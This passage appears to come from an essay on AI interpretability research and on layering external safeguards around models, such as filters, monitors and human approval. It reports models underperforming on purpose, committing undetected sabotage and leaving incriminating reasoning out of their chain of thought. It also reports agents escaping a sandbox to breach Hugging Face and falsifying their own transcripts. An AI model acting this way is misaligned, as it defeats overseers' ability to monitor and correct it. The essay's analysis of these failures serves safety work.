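Amodei hopes that developers will eventually be able to give a model something like a medical scan. They would look for problems such as deception, correct what they found through training, and scan again to check the result. In April 2025 he bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, and Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He also acknowledged that although researchers had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized commercial model, even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, they had found at most about 3%.

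Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that the remaining 97% will ever add up to an explanation that people can use. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that a model whose weights fill terabytes can't be reduced to something a person can hold in mind. An explanation short enough to follow would have to leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks arise. They also point out that researchers took months to explain how a 70-billion-parameter model does one task, and that the explanation became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly.

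Hendrycks and Hiscott argue from redundancy that single components reveal less about a model than its overall organisation does, because models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers. They therefore recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons. They say this approach has already made models more honest, more robust to adversarial attacks and able to unlearn dangerous concepts.

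The point about unusual cases is strong, because an auditor certifying a model can't ignore them. The argument from missing layers is weaker, because a model can keep most of its behaviour and still lose the function that matters. Removing a single critical weight can ruin a model that tolerates the loss of many others. Working with broad patterns of activity doesn't avoid the problem of deletion either. In the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, RMU, an unlearning method of this kind, was much easier to reverse than data filtering.

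Since 2025, some researchers have also become more optimistic about reading individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when their positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2–4% aren't yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and the audits behind it preliminary. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also describes neurons as predictable and easy to summarise. Both papers come from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

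The companion study by Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), provides some independent support. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. A fact spread over several paths may therefore be hard to edit but still readable. This weakens the claim that redundancy always reduces interpretability, although a list of readable neurons is still far from a tested circuit.

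Other researchers defend a more modest aim called debuggability. A debuggable model would let developers trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism predictably, and prove that the failure can't occur for any input in a clearly defined set. The set might contain every valid request to a simple banking tool, but not everything a person could type. The explanation of the failure wouldn't have to be unique, because if another circuit could produce the same failure within the set, an exhaustive search would find an input that triggers it.

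This is the most direct answer to redundancy, because the guarantee covers every pathway without requiring anyone to list them. But the guarantee is hard to obtain, because someone has to define the failure precisely enough for a computer to check, which is much easier for a forbidden command than for deception. Standard attention layers are also hard to verify mathematically. Even a successful proof would not cover the unexpected situations that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

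A more pessimistic argument is that flexible pathways make causal tests of harmful intent, such as ablating a suspected mechanism, less reliable. If the network can produce the behaviour in many other ways, the mechanism may have contributed to it even when ablation changes nothing, and the intent may remain even when the behaviour stops. An attacker might also find inputs that produce harmful output while keeping internal activity close to the range a monitor classes as normal.

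Self-repair gives this argument some support, but only part of the measured repair comes from real backups, and larger models recovered less in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues. A network that has backups for copying a name also may not have them for a complex plan. The argument is a good reason not to trust a single ablation or monitor, but it doesn't show that a broader set of tests would fail.

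Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Nanda and colleagues announced in December 2025 that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems and measuring the results. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards research that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. His reasons include the need to investigate real incidents and the concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These changes support the sceptics' doubts about complete explanations, but not their view that interpretability has had almost no practical benefit.

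### Putting the redundancy outside the network

If redundancy helps safeguards but makes the network harder to edit, developers could move it out of the network. They would put several documented safeguards around the model, such as input filters, monitors, restricted permissions and human approval for risky actions. Inside the model, they would keep important mechanisms as separate as possible and avoid unnecessary duplicates.

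The main advantage is that developers would know where every layer is. To change a rule, they could update each filter and monitor without searching through billions of weights. They could also switch off one layer at a time, or several together, to measure how much the others catch. Running the same experiment inside a network requires finding the backups first.

But the internal half of the proposal takes a lot of computation. Weight-sparse networks need far more than ordinary ones, and less demanding methods separate only the capabilities that developers choose in advance. External layers also take computation. OpenAI monitors outside customers' use of Astra whenever it involves tools, and acknowledges that this requires significant computing power. Adding filters also increases false alarms. If three filters each block 1% of legitimate requests and their mistakes are independent, together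 they block about 3%.

The greatest risk is that the layers of protection fail together. If a model leaves incriminating information out of its chain of thought (its written reasoning), a second monitor that reads the same chain of thought adds little protection. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include such information. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. OpenAI notes that the tests were adversarial and that Astra generally respects safety restrictions better than its predecessor, but concludes that auditors need techniques that go beyond the chain of thought.

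This also makes one of OpenAI's results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of the improvement could be due to Astra leaving things out of that reasoning.

Layers can also fail in more ordinary ways. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, James Henry (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Henry also cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found that the agents had researched how to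 falsify their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. A monitor and a later investigation could therefore both rely on a record that the agents had altered.

Layers are more likely to fail separately if they use different evidence. One might read the model's text, another its internal activity, and a third the network traffic from its actions, recorded where the model can't alter it. Even then, the layers may share weaknesses. Both halves of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' system start as copies of the model they examine, so they may inherit some of its blind spots. The same company often builds the model, the monitors and the tests. Sweta Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) that OpenAI now tests its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including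 attempts to disable them, but that much safety testing across the industry remains in-house.

External layers also work only when the model runs on systems the developer controls. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters and monitors, and can try to remove its internal safeguards. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to remove dangerous capabilities before release when they plan to publish the weights, which is also when a failed removal is hardest to correct afterwards.
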